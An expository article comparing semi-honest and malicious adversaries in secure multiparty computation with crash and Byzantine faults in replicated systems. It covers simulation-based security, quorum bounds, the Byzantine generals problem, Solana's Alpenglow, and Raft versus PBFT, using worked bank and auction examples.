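# Semi-honest and malicious adversaries in cryptography, crash and Byzantine faults in distributed systems

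## Parties, faults and what it means for a protocol to be secure

A protocol is a set of instructions for completing a joint task by exchanging messages. It specifies what each participant, or party, sends and to whom, what it computes from the replies, and when it stops. The parties may be people, companies or machines. Two branches of computer science study what happens when some parties do not behave as the instructions assume. Distributed computing developed around machines that break down. Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, deals with parties who hold private data and want a joint result from it but do not trust one another. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) separates the two fields by intent, assigning crashes and other inadvertent faults to distributed computing and deliberately malicious behaviour to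 secure multiparty computation. In practice the fields overlap a good deal, because distributed computing also considers faults in which a machine may do anything.

Two firms want to buy the same licence. Firm 1 would pay 40 million and firm 2 would pay 55 million, and they want to learn whose bid is higher without revealing their bids to each other. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem. Pinkas and Lindell (2007), in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation in the Presence of Malicious Adversaries*, write it as F(x, y) = 1 if and only if x > y, where both sides learn that one bit and nothing else. A rule that maps the parties' inputs to their outputs in this way is called a functionality. The problem would be trivial with a trusted broker, since both firms could privately tell the broker their bids and wait for the answer, but the protocol has to work without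 one.

A bank might keep an account balance on several servers, called replicas, so that the record survives the loss of one machine. The replicas do not need to keep data private from each other, but they must all apply the same updates in the same order. If the balance is 200, adding a deposit of 100 and then 10 per cent interest gives 330, but adding the interest first gives 320. If two replicas receive these updates in different orders and apply them as they arrive, their records will differ, and a customer who queries both cannot tell which is right.

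### Faults and adversaries

The mildest fault is a crash fault, in which one of the bank's servers stops and sends nothing more. Everything it sent before then was correct. In an omission fault, the server keeps running, but some of the messages it should send or receive are lost. Under a naive protocol, a server that misses the deposit but receives the interest instruction would hold 220. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour, whatever its cause, which could be a bad memory chip, a bug or an intruder. The server may equivocate, reporting 330 to one server and 320 to another. It may also invent updates, or behave correctly for a year and then do either. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger on a plan of attack. Since arbitrary behaviour includes going silent, a protocol that withstands a given number of Byzantine servers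 also withstands the same number of crashed ones.

Cryptographers model attacks on a protocol as the work of one adversary that controls some of the parties, called the corrupted parties, and pools whatever they see. A semi-honest adversary, also called honest-but-curious or passive, has the corrupted parties follow the protocol exactly, but searches their view for anything they should not have learned. Their view consists of their inputs, their random choices and the messages they received. A malicious, or active, adversary may have them deviate from the protocol in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, place a third type between these two, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught.

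The two fields' terms correspond only for the most severe behavior. "Malicious" and "Byzantine" describe the same freedom of action, but "semi-honest" and "crash" have almost nothing in common. A crashed machine stops running the protocol and doesn't spy on anyone, while a semi-honest party completes every step and tries to learn as much as it can. For the bank, a semi-honest replica is not faulty, because reading the balance does not harm the agreement between copies, but for the two firms it is exactly the threat they began with.

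A semi-honest party must follow the protocol exactly, including in how it picks its random numbers. Lindell (2017), in the tutorial *How To Simulate It*, warns that a party that picks them in a non-random way is no longer semi-honest and may be able to break the protocol completely. His example is oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver chooses one to learn. The receiver learns nothing about the other bit, and the sender does not find out which one the receiver chose. In the protocol, the sender publishes a function that anyone can compute but only the sender can invert. The receiver replies with two numbers. It computes one by applying the function to a random value and samples the other directly from the function's possible outputs, so it knows the input only for the first. The sender inverts both numbers and uses each result to mask one bit. The receiver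 knows only one of these results, so it can unmask only that bit.

A receiver who follows the protocol gets one bit, but one who puts random values through the function both times gets both. The sender cannot notice, because the function's outputs look the same as numbers picked directly at random. A proof of semi-honest security for this protocol is therefore valid, but it does not cover a receiver who changes one line of code.

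The weaker, semi-honest model is still useful when parties essentially trust one another and only want to ensure that no record of their data ends up in someone else's files. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) add the case of parties who will act honestly but cannot guarantee that nobody will break into their storage later. They also note that semi-honest protocols are often the basis for protocols that withstand more powerful attackers.

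### From a checklist to an ideal world

The obvious way to define security is to list what must not happen. Slides from Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011) do this for an auction, pairing each property with a way of cheating. Correctness stops a bidder from winning with a bid below the highest. Independence of inputs stops a bidder from arranging that its own bid always comes out on top. Fairness stops a bidder from breaking off the auction when it sees that it has lost. Privacy heads the list, but it does not guarantee most of the others. Lindell and Pinkas point out that under some encryption schemes, a rival can turn an encryption of $100 into a valid encryption of $101, outbidding the sealed bid by a dollar without learning the original amount.

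That example also shows the problem with lists, which contain only what someone has thought of. Evans and colleagues call this a "laundry list" approach and observe that nobody can tell when the list is complete. Lindell and Pinkas add that different applications need different properties, so a list that suits auctions may miss what matters in an election.

Some entries are also hard to define on their own, especially correctness. Suppose firm 2 cheats and firm 1 receives the answer "firm 2's bid is at least as high". Some bid by firm 2 would always make this answer true, so a definition that only requires such an input to exist could be met even if firm 2 never chose a bid. Lindell finds this definition very unsatisfactory because the input may be infeasible to find, or easy to find only for someone who already knows the honest party's input.

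The definition that replaced the list goes back to the broker. Cryptographers describe an ideal world in which an incorruptible trusted party does the computing, and they count a real protocol as secure if no attack on it achieves more than an attacker could achieve in that ideal world. For two parties, one of them corrupted, the ideal run goes like this:

1. Each firm has its bid. The adversary, who controls one firm, may also hold side information, such as a rumour about the other firm's budget.
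2. The honest firm sends its true bid to the trusted party. The corrupted firm sends its true bid, or some other number, or a message that aborts the run. In the last case the trusted party informs the honest firm and everything ends.
3. The trusted party computes the functionality on the numbers it received and gives the corrupted firm its output.
4. The adversary replies "continue" or "abort". On "continue" the honest firm gets its output too. On "abort" it gets only a notice that the run has ended.
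5. The honest firm outputs whatever the trusted party sent it. The adversary outputs anything it can efficiently compute from what it has seen.

The definition lets the adversary halt the run because, when two parties exchange messages, one of them learns the result first and can refuse to send the last message. A protocol that meets this definition is secure with abort.

In the real world there is no trusted party. The honest firm follows the protocol, and the adversary sends whatever it likes in the corrupted firm's name. Write π for the protocol, f for the functionality, x and y for the inputs, z for the adversary's side information, i for the corrupted party and κ for the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys. The protocol is secure if for every efficient real-world adversary A there is an efficient ideal-world adversary S such that, for every i, x,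 y and z,

$$\{\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S(z),i}(x,y,\kappa)\}\ \stackrel{c}{\equiv}\ \{\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A(z),i}(x,y,\kappa)\}$$

Each side of the formula is a pair: what the honest party outputs and what the adversary outputs. The sign between them means that no efficient program, handed a pair from one of the two worlds, can tell which world it came from noticeably better than by guessing. ("Efficient" means running in time polynomial in κ; there are also definitions that grant the adversary unlimited computing power.)

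Whatever A can bring about by attacking the real protocol, the simulator S can bring about in an ideal world where its only moves are choosing an input and possibly halting. This covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Most of the properties listed earlier follow. Privacy holds because the adversary's half of the pair looks the same in both worlds, and in the ideal world it depends only on the adversary's own input, side information and output. Correctness holds because the honest party's half also looks the same in both worlds, where the correct result is the one computed from the number that the corrupted firm in effect handed to the trusted party. Independence holds because, in the ideal world, the trusted party receives all bids before it releases any output. Fairness does not follow, because the definition explicitly allows the adversary to halt.

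The formula has to compare pairs rather than the two outputs separately. Lindell imagines a protocol that should give two parties independent random samples from their combined data, but instead gives both the same sample. Each party's view alone looks exactly as it should, and only the joint distribution shows that party 1 knows party 2's sample.

Most of a security proof consists of constructing S. Usually, S runs A as a subroutine and plays the honest party's role towards it. If A controls firm 2, S has to send it convincing messages from "firm 1" without knowing firm 1's bid. S also has to work out which bid firm 2's replies amount to (extraction), pass that bid to the trusted party, and make the simulated conversation end in the answer the trusted party returns. If S succeeds, firm 2 gained nothing useful from the real conversation beyond the answer, because it could have produced an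 equally convincing conversation alone.

The simulator can read a party's hidden bid out of its messages, but the other firm can't, because the simulator can rewind the adversary to an earlier point and try again, which no real participant can do. In Lindell's proof for a protocol that tosses one coin, the simulator must make the result match a bit fixed by the trusted party. It reruns the conversation until the bits agree, which takes about two attempts on average.

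The ideal world also determines what counts as an attack. Heath's *CS 598DH Secure Computation* gives several examples. Suppose Alice and Bob compute (x + y) mod N, and a corrupted Alice learns all of Bob's y. This is not an attack, because she can always subtract x from the sum. If Alice can force the result to be zero whatever y is, the protocol is broken, because in the ideal world she would have to choose x without seeing y. In another example, Alice and Bob hold numbers from 0 to 7 and are supposed to learn only whether x < y, but Alice learns the leading binary digit of y. This is not an attack either, because she could have learned that digit from the trusted party by entering 3, since y is greater than 3 exactly when its leading digit is 1.

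Entering 3 when the true number is different is called input substitution, and no protocol can prevent it by itself. Lindell and Pinkas list it with refusing to take part and quitting early as things a protocol cannot prevent when there is no honest majority. Firm 2 can therefore enter any figure and learn whether firm 1's bid is above or below it. If firm 1 agrees to repeat the comparison with the same bid, firm 2 can halve the range each time and identify one value among 128 in seven runs. Every run would be secure by the definition, because the leak comes from the output itself. The parties should therefore decide whether an output is safe to reveal before they choose a protocol.

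### When malicious security is not enough

Under the standard definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties, who may do anything, can still be insecure against semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol. Heath gives a small example. Party 1 holds a bit x, party 2 holds a bit y, and only party 2 is supposed to learn x AND y. Party 1 sends x to party 2, who computes the result.

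This protocol counts as secure against a malicious party 2. The simulator submits y = 1 to the trusted party, which returns x AND 1 = x. The simulator then gives x to the adversary as the message from party 1, which matches the real run exactly. If party 1 is corrupted instead, the simulator takes whatever bit party 1 sends and submits it to the trusted party as x.

Now let party 2 be semi-honest with y = 0. Its correct output is 0 for every x, so it should learn nothing about x, yet it receives x. The semi-honest simulator must reproduce party 2's view from y = 0 and the output 0. Neither depends on x, so the simulator can only guess x, and the protocol is not secure in the semi-honest model. This odd result arises because the semi-honest simulator must use the party's actual input, while the malicious simulator may choose a different one.

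Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, treat this as a technicality of the definition. They propose letting the semi-honest adversary change its input, as a malicious one can, and then follow the protocol. With this change, malicious security does imply semi-honest security. Oded Goldreich's textbook on the foundations of cryptography describes a similar model, called "augmented" semi-honest behaviour.

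The repair puts the definitions back in the expected order of strength, but it doesn't protect party 1, whose bit still goes to party 2 even when party 2 uses its true input and should learn nothing. Someone choosing a protocol for partners who follow the rules but are curious should therefore check that it also meets the original semi-honest definition, at least when some choice of input would reveal everything the other party has. In the bid comparison, however, no single figure firm 2 could enter would reveal firm 1's exact bid, so a protocol in which firm 1 simply sends its bid is insecure against both kinds of adversary.

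### Commitments, signatures, error bounds and shares

Protocol designers use a fairly small set of tools to meet these definitions. One is the commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value now and reveals it later; until then the receiver learns nothing about it (hiding), and the sender cannot change it (binding). Evans and colleagues give an efficient construction from a hash function H, a public function that scrambles its input into a short string. To commit to a value x, the sender picks a random r and publishes the hash of x and r together, then later reveals both so that anyone can recompute the string. The security argument treats H as a random function. With a commitment, two parties can toss a coin by message. Party 1 commits to a random bit, party 2 replies with a random bit of its own, and party 1 opens its commitment. The result is 0 if the bits agree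 and 1 if they differ. Party 2 must choose its bit without knowing party 1's, and party 1 cannot change its bit after seeing the reply, though it can still refuse to open the commitment if it dislikes the result. Semi-honest parties don't need a commitment, since one of them can toss a coin and tell the other the result.

A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The signer produces it with a private key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge it. In the bank example, a server that sends a signed "330" to one server and a signed "320" to another leaves lasting proof that it equivocated. In the firms' example, signatures can partly prevent input substitution, because the functionality can accept only a bid that carries, say, a lender's signature on the amount. The secure computation must then also check that signature.

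Security claims usually have two parameters. The computational parameter κ, typically 128 or 256, measures how hard it is to break the cryptography by offline computation. The statistical parameter σ, typically 40 or 80, covers attacks that get one try per run, such as guessing a random value that the honest party is about to choose. An error of 2<sup>-40</sup> means that such a guess succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion runs. A system that ran the protocol a million times a day, under attack every time, would expect one failure in roughly 3,000 years. Forty bits is acceptable for σ because a faster computer does not give the attacker another try, but it would be far too short for a key, because a computer can try 2<sup>40</sup> keys quickly.

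Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that enough of them together recover it and fewer reveal nothing about it. In Adi Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value of a random polynomial at 0, and the shares are its values at other points. To share the secret 5 among three parties so that any two can recover it, the dealer picks a random slope, here 2, and computes f(i) = 5 + 2i mod 11, where "mod 11" means keeping the remainder after division by 11. The shares at 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 9 and 0. Any two shares determine the line, and so the secret. Party 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share alone, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 matches that share with exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely.

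This works as long as the parties report their shares truthfully. Suppose party 3 reports 4 instead of 0. Combined with party 1's share of 7, that gives the line 3 + 4i, so the two of them recover 3 as the secret, and nothing shows them that it is wrong. If party 2 adds its 9, the three points no longer lie on one line, so everyone can see that someone lied, but not who, because any two of the points lie on a line.

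## Working out how many replicas are needed for crash and for Byzantine faults

In the secret-sharing example, adding a fourth party would reveal who had lied. Its true share is 2, which lies on one line with the shares of parties 1 and 2, while party 3's false share is off that line. The bank similarly needs enough servers that a given number of faulty ones cannot make the others' records disagree.

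### Counting quorums

Suppose n servers vote on the order of updates, and up to f of them may fail. Each server votes for one update per position in the sequence. An update takes a position once a quorum, a set of servers large enough to make the decision binding, has voted for it.

A quorum can have at most n − f members. Up to f servers may never answer, and without a reliable time limit on messages, nobody can tell a crashed server from a slow one. A rule that required more than n − f votes could therefore leave the bank waiting forever. Two quorums of n − f servers have at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common.

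If servers can only crash, any two quorums need to share only one server. A server that follows the protocol until it stops never votes for two updates in the same position, so two rival updates cannot both get a quorum of votes. The smallest possible overlap, n − 2f, must therefore be at least 1, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1. For f = 1 this means three servers with quorums of two, and for f = 2, five servers with quorums of three.

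Now suppose server B, one of three, is Byzantine. It tells A that it votes for the deposit first and tells C that it votes for the interest first. A counts two votes for the deposit, C counts two for the interest, and their balances come out at 330 and 320. The bank could demand all three votes, but then B could halt everything by staying silent. To rule out both attacks, the common part of any two quorums must contain at least one honest server, so it needs f + 1 members:

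$$n - 2f \ge f + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

For f = 1, the bank needs four servers and quorums of three. Any two quorums share at least two servers, at most one of which is faulty. For f = 2, it needs seven servers and quorums of five, any two of which share at least three servers. Simple majorities of four out of seven could share only one server, and that server might be faulty. A full protocol also needs rules for split votes, which use the same quorums.

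### The Byzantine generals

The quorum count blames slow messages for part of the cost. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, arrived at the same number for a network without that problem. In their model every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone notices when a message is missing. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

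1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

In a computer system, the commander is the source of an input, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are the processors that must all use the same reading.

With three generals and one traitor, there is no solution if messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent both orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which breaks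 the first condition.

The result extends to larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one, because each of the three could play the parts of two of the six. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement is no easier, because a method for getting loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other would also give a method for exact agreement. They warn readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning" about three generals, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They refer to a rigorous proof in their earlier work.

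Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. Lamport later credited the original four-processor algorithm to Shostak. The table shows the loyal lieutenants in two runs. In the first, a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 misreports the order. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to the other two.

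| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other lieutenants | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
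| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | retreat |

When the commander lies, Lieutenant 1 may discard the order he received directly, because the second condition applies only when the commander is loyal. If the commander sends three different values, there is no majority and every loyal lieutenant uses the default, "retreat". To handle two traitors among seven generals, each lieutenant passes on what he heard by running the one-traitor procedure with the other lieutenants, which adds another step of messages. In general, the method takes f + 1 steps to handle f traitors.

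### What moves the bound

Signatures remove the ambiguity that kept the three generals from reaching agreement. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a signed "retreat" that the commander never sent. If the commander signs conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor, and apply the same rule, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages work for any number of traitors, though the problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal.

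Agreement still takes f + 1 rounds with signed messages. With fewer, traitors could hold back a signed order and show it to one loyal lieutenant in the last round, too late for him to pass it on. The algorithm accepts an order in round f + 1 only if it carries f + 1 different signatures, at least one of which belongs to a loyal general who has already sent the order to everyone. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong showed in 1983 how to reach agreement with far fewer messages, and proved that f + 1 rounds are necessary even with signatures.

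With signatures and a punctual network, a bank's servers can reach agreement despite almost any number of corrupted servers, but customers also have to learn the result. Sridhar, Tas and colleagues show in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* that customers can rely on a system with up to 99% corrupted servers only if they follow it continuously and relay what they hear to one another. If customers only listen, the limit is 49%, because a corrupted majority can produce two complete, properly signed histories and show them to different customers. The limit is also 49% for customers who relay messages but are sometimes offline, if they want both agreement and progress. A protocol can still keep these customers' records consistent with up to 99% corrupted servers if it guarantees progress only up to 49%.

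Signatures help much less when the network is unreliable. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied partial synchrony. In one version of this model, a limit on message delays holds only after some unknown moment. They found that Byzantine agreement needs 3f + 1 servers even with signatures. The three-server example shows why. B can sign both of its conflicting votes while the network delays messages between A and C. Neither A nor C can wait for the other, which may have crashed. When the delayed messages arrive, B's signatures prove that it equivocated, but A and C have already updated their balances.

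A network is asynchronous if no limit on message delays ever holds. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one server may crash, however many servers there are, because some order of message deliveries keeps them undecided forever. Randomized protocols avoid this by reducing the probability of endless indecision to zero, and with them 3f + 1 servers suffice against f Byzantine faults. Protocols used in practice more commonly guarantee agreement at all times but progress only while message delays stay within some limit. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes UpRight, a library that takes this approach and adds Byzantine fault tolerance to existing services.

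Trusted hardware can reduce the number of replicas needed back to 2f + 1. In designs such as the attested append-only memory that Byung-Gon Chun and colleagues published in 2007, each server contains a small module that attaches a signed sequence number to every message and never issues the same number twice. A corrupted server can still send false messages or none at all, but it can't send A a vote for the deposit and C a vote for the interest with the same number. It is therefore enough again for any two quorums to share one server, even a corrupt one. This guarantee depends on the module, though, and in a group of three, an attacker who breaks B's module can make A and C disagree as before.

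| Faults and protection | Network | Servers needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | Quorum counting |
| Byzantine, no signatures | Synchronous | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | Lamport and colleagues |
| Byzantine, signatures, agreement among servers only | Synchronous | f + 2 | 3 | 4 | Dolev and Strong; f + 1 rounds |
| Byzantine, signatures, customers who only listen | Synchronous | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | Sridhar and colleagues |
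| Byzantine, with or without signatures | Partially synchronous | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer |
| Byzantine, trusted hardware against equivocation | Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | Chun and colleagues |
| Crash or Byzantine, deterministic protocol | Asynchronous | No number is enough | – | – | Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |

### Mixed faults and Solana's Alpenglow

A bank may expect several crashes but at most one server that lies. Let b be the number of Byzantine servers and c the number of crashed ones. A quorum can then have at most n − b − c members, two quorums share at least n − 2b − 2c, and this common part must be larger than b. So

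$$n > 3b + 2c$$

Clement and colleagues state the same bound with different variables. UpRight needs 2u + r + 1 servers to keep running despite u failures, of which up to r may be commission failures, where a server sends something the protocol does not prescribe. Setting u = b + c and r = b gives 3b + 2c + 1. A system that survives two crashes needs five servers. It needs six if one of the two failures may be Byzantine, and seven if both may be. Only u + r + 1 servers, or four of the six in the second case, have to run the application, because once the order of requests is settled, r + 1 matching answers must include at least one from a server without a commission failure.

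The blockchain Solana applies this trade-off on a much larger scale. A blockchain is a ledger that many independently run servers, called validators, maintain together. Solana weights each validator's vote by its stake, the amount of the network's currency committed to it. *Alpenglow* (Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents a new agreement protocol for Solana on behalf of Anza, a company that develops Solana's core software. It describes the protocol's resilience as "20+20", meaning that the protocol tolerates up to 20% adversarial stake and a further 20% that does not respond. Since 3 × 20 + 2 × 20 = 100, the design is exactly at the limit of the mixed-fault formula, and strictly the two shares together must stay slightly below it. With 40% of the stake faulty, 60% remains to form a quorum, and any two quorums of 60% have at least 20% in common.

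A conventional protocol with quorums of just over two thirds can withstand an attacker with almost a third of the stake, provided that all other validators are working. Under Alpenglow, an attacker with more than a fifth could in principle back two conflicting quorums, even with every honest validator online. In return, Solana can tolerate more crashes and finalise blocks faster. Alpenglow finalises a block of transactions after one round of voting if 80% of the stake takes part, and after two rounds if only 60% does.

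The fast path is the other reason for the 20% figure. Lewis-Pye and O'Grady (2025) place Alpenglow among protocols that finalise after a proposal and a single round of votes, and that assume n ≥ 5f + 1. Suppose there are six servers, one of them Byzantine, and a server treats an update as final once it has seen five votes, then drops out. The others must be able to work out what it finalised from the reports of five servers. At least four of those five took part in the original vote, and at least three report it truthfully, so at most two reports can support anything else. With five servers and quorums of four, the reports could split two against two. *Kudzu*, by Shoup, Sliwinski and Vonlanthen, gives a more flexible version, n = 3f + 2p + 1, where p is the number of servers that can misbehave without the protocol losing its fast path. Setting p = f gives 5f + 1, while p = 0 needs only 3f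 + 1 servers but loses the fast path as soon as one of them fails.

Alpenglow's voting component, Votor, replaced Solana's original protocol on the live network on 21 October 2026, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026). Rotor, the planned component for distributing block data, had no release date then, and in November Anza's chief executive still placed it in a later release, according to COINTURK's *Solana, 2027 yol haritasında hız ve kapasite artışını açıkladı* (2026). The advertised fall in finality time from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds is Anza's figure. Its 2025 estimate came from simulations that left out computing time, and a month after the launch The Block's *Solana drops 'mainnet beta' label and adopts protocol version 1.0* (2026) still called 150 milliseconds a target.

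All these counts assume that failures will stay within f replicas, or within 20% of the stake, which is doubtful when many replicas run the same software. Shortly before the switch, Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) reported that the migration excluded Firedancer, an independently written validator program, so its operators had to move temporarily to software based on Anza's Agave. A single bug in the shared code could then affect far more than 20% of the stake at once. Clement and colleagues concede that, for replication in general, there may be no feasible way to tolerate a software bug that lets an intruder take over every replica.

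### Byzantine faults without an attacker

Castro and Liskov write in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* that operator mistakes can also cause Byzantine faults. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) wrote *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* for engineers who doubted that such faults occur in real hardware. The paper defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that "presents different symptoms to different observers". One of its cases is a series of incidents in the digital control system of a fly-by-wire airliner that nearly got that aircraft type grounded.

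Lamport and colleagues describe a simple case in which a faulty unit puts a voltage on a wire about halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so some processors read it as 0 and others as 1. Connecting every processor to the same wire therefore does not guarantee that they all receive the same input.

Checksums do not always catch this either. Lee Pike's *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes* (2009), drawing on Driscoll and colleagues, explains that two receivers can read different data and each find that the checksum matches. For example, a message might be 10?, where the last bit is marginal, followed by a check bit that makes the number of 1s even. If the check bit is marginal too, one receiver may read 100 with check bit 1 and another may read 101 with check bit 0, and both messages pass the check.

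A system with enough replicas can still fail to agree if its software handles disagreement badly. NASA's *Test Stories* describe agreement failures on the space shuttle between its input/output units and its four general-purpose computers. The developers had foreseen that an error might reach only some of the computers and had written special handling for it. But they had not designed that handling correctly for Byzantine faults, so the computers could still disagree.

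A network switch caused a more ambiguous failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on 2 November 2020. *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook, 2020) reports that the company's dashboard and programming interface were out for six hours and 33 minutes. The switch kept signalling to its neighbours that it was working while it dropped some of their packets, and each connected server had trouble with only part of its traffic. One of those servers belonged to a cluster running etcd, a database that keeps its copies consistent by majority vote. The switch recovered after six minutes, but by then the failure had set off much longer-lasting problems, including the promotion of new primary databases and an overload of the authentication databases.

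The switch failure fits Driscoll and colleagues' definition of a Byzantine fault, because different servers saw different symptoms. Under UpRight's classification, however, it was an omission failure, because the switch lost messages but did not falsify any. A majority-voting cluster should in principle have enough members to survive one badly connected server, so going from 2f + 1 to 3f + 1 replicas would not by itself have addressed the cause.

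## Running the replicas and paying for the stronger guarantee

The etcd database in the Cloudflare incident uses Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashed servers but not ones that send false messages. Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published Raft in 2014 as an easier alternative to Paxos, Leslie Lamport's older protocol for the same job.

### One deposit under Raft

Suppose the bank runs Raft on three servers, A, B and C. Raft divides time into terms, each with at most one leader, and A leads the current one. A deposit of 100 then takes four steps:

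1. The customer sends the request to A, which puts it in the next free position of its log, say position 8.
2. A sends the entry to B and C.
3. B and C store the entry and acknowledge it.
4. When the first acknowledgement arrives, two of the three servers hold the entry. A applies the deposit and answers the customer, and its next message tells B and C to apply it too.

If A crashes, B or C stops receiving A's regular messages, starts a new term and asks for votes. A server votes once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. A candidate needs votes from a majority of servers, and a majority stored the deposit, so at least one of the servers whose votes it needs has the deposit and won't vote for a candidate without it. Paxos needs similarly little communication. With a stable leader, it takes one round trip and a number of messages proportional to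 n, according to *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018).

The followers trust whatever the leader sends. *T-RBFT* (2026) points out that a Byzantine leader under Raft can alter transactions or send different ones to different followers. If A sends B the deposit and C the interest for position 8, both followers acknowledge. They never compare entries with each other, so they end up with balances of 330 and 320.

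### The same deposit under PBFT

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, introduced the protocol now called PBFT, on which many later designs build. It calls the leader the primary, the other replicas backups, and a period under one primary a view. With four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, and replica 0 as primary, the deposit goes through like this:

1. **Request.** The customer signs the request and sends it to the primary.
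2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number, again 8, and sends the backups a signed message with the view, the number and a hash of the request. A backup accepts it only if the signatures are correct, the view is current, the number lies in a permitted range, and the backup has not accepted a different request for the same view and number.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts sends a prepare message to all other replicas. A replica counts as prepared when it holds the request, the pre-prepare and 2f matching prepares from different backups, including its own if it is a backup. With f = 1, three replicas then support the same request.
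4. **Commit.** Each prepared replica sends a commit message to all others. A replica that holds 2f + 1 matching commits executes the deposit, once it has executed everything with a lower number.
5. **Reply.** Every replica answers the customer directly. The customer waits for f + 1 matching answers, at least one of which must come from an honest replica.

Without the pre-prepare phase, the replicas would have to number requests in order of arrival. A dishonest primary could then forward the deposit first to some backups and the interest first to others, so that neither request would gather a quorum for number 8. It could do the same with every later number. The permitted range of sequence numbers prevents the primary from using up the sequence by jumping to an enormous number.

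In the prepare phase, backups compare the proposals they received from the primary. Two different requests for sequence number 8 would each need the support of three of the four replicas, and any two such groups share an honest replica, which never supports both. If backups acted on the proposals without comparing them, the primary could equivocate, as in Raft, by sending different requests to different backups.

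The need for the commit phase is less obvious, because the prepare phase already produces agreement within a view. Suppose replicas executed a request as soon as they were prepared. Replica 0 proposes the deposit to replicas 1 and 2 only. Replica 2's prepare reaches replica 1, which executes the deposit, but replica 1's prepare to replica 2 is delayed. The network then cuts replica 1 off, replica 0 stops sending messages, and after some timeouts replica 2 takes over as primary. It collects reports from replicas 0, 2 and 3. Replica 0 falsely reports nothing, replica 3 never received the deposit, and replica 2 has too few prepares to prove anything. Sequence number 8 therefore appears unused, and the new primary assigns it to the interest. The other replicas apply the interest first, although replica 1 has already applied the deposit.

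The commit phase makes replica 1 wait for three commits, at least two of them from honest replicas that are prepared. Any three reports to a new primary include at least one from those two replicas, with proof that it was prepared. Alpenglow can finalise after a single round of votes because it assumes more replicas for each Byzantine one.

| Messages between servers for one request | Formula | f = 1 | f = 10 |
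|---|---|---|---|
| Raft, 2f + 1 servers | 2(n − 1) | 4 | 40 |
| PBFT pre-prepare, 3f + 1 servers | n − 1 | 3 | 30 |
| PBFT prepare | (n − 1)² | 9 | 900 |
| PBFT commit | n(n − 1) | 12 | 930 |
| PBFT total | 2n(n − 1) | 24 | 1,860 |

The table leaves out the customer's messages and covers only the case where every server responds. Real systems send fewer messages per request, because a leader under load can put many requests into one proposal.

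### Replacing the leader

A backup in PBFT starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer expires before the backup has executed the request, it stops taking part in the current view and sends everyone a view-change message. This message includes the pre-prepare and 2f signed prepares as proof for every request that the backup has prepared since its last agreed checkpoint. The next primary, which the view number determines, gathers 2f + 1 view-change messages, including its own, and sends them all to the backups with its new proposals. The backups repeat the primary's calculation to check that it left nothing out.

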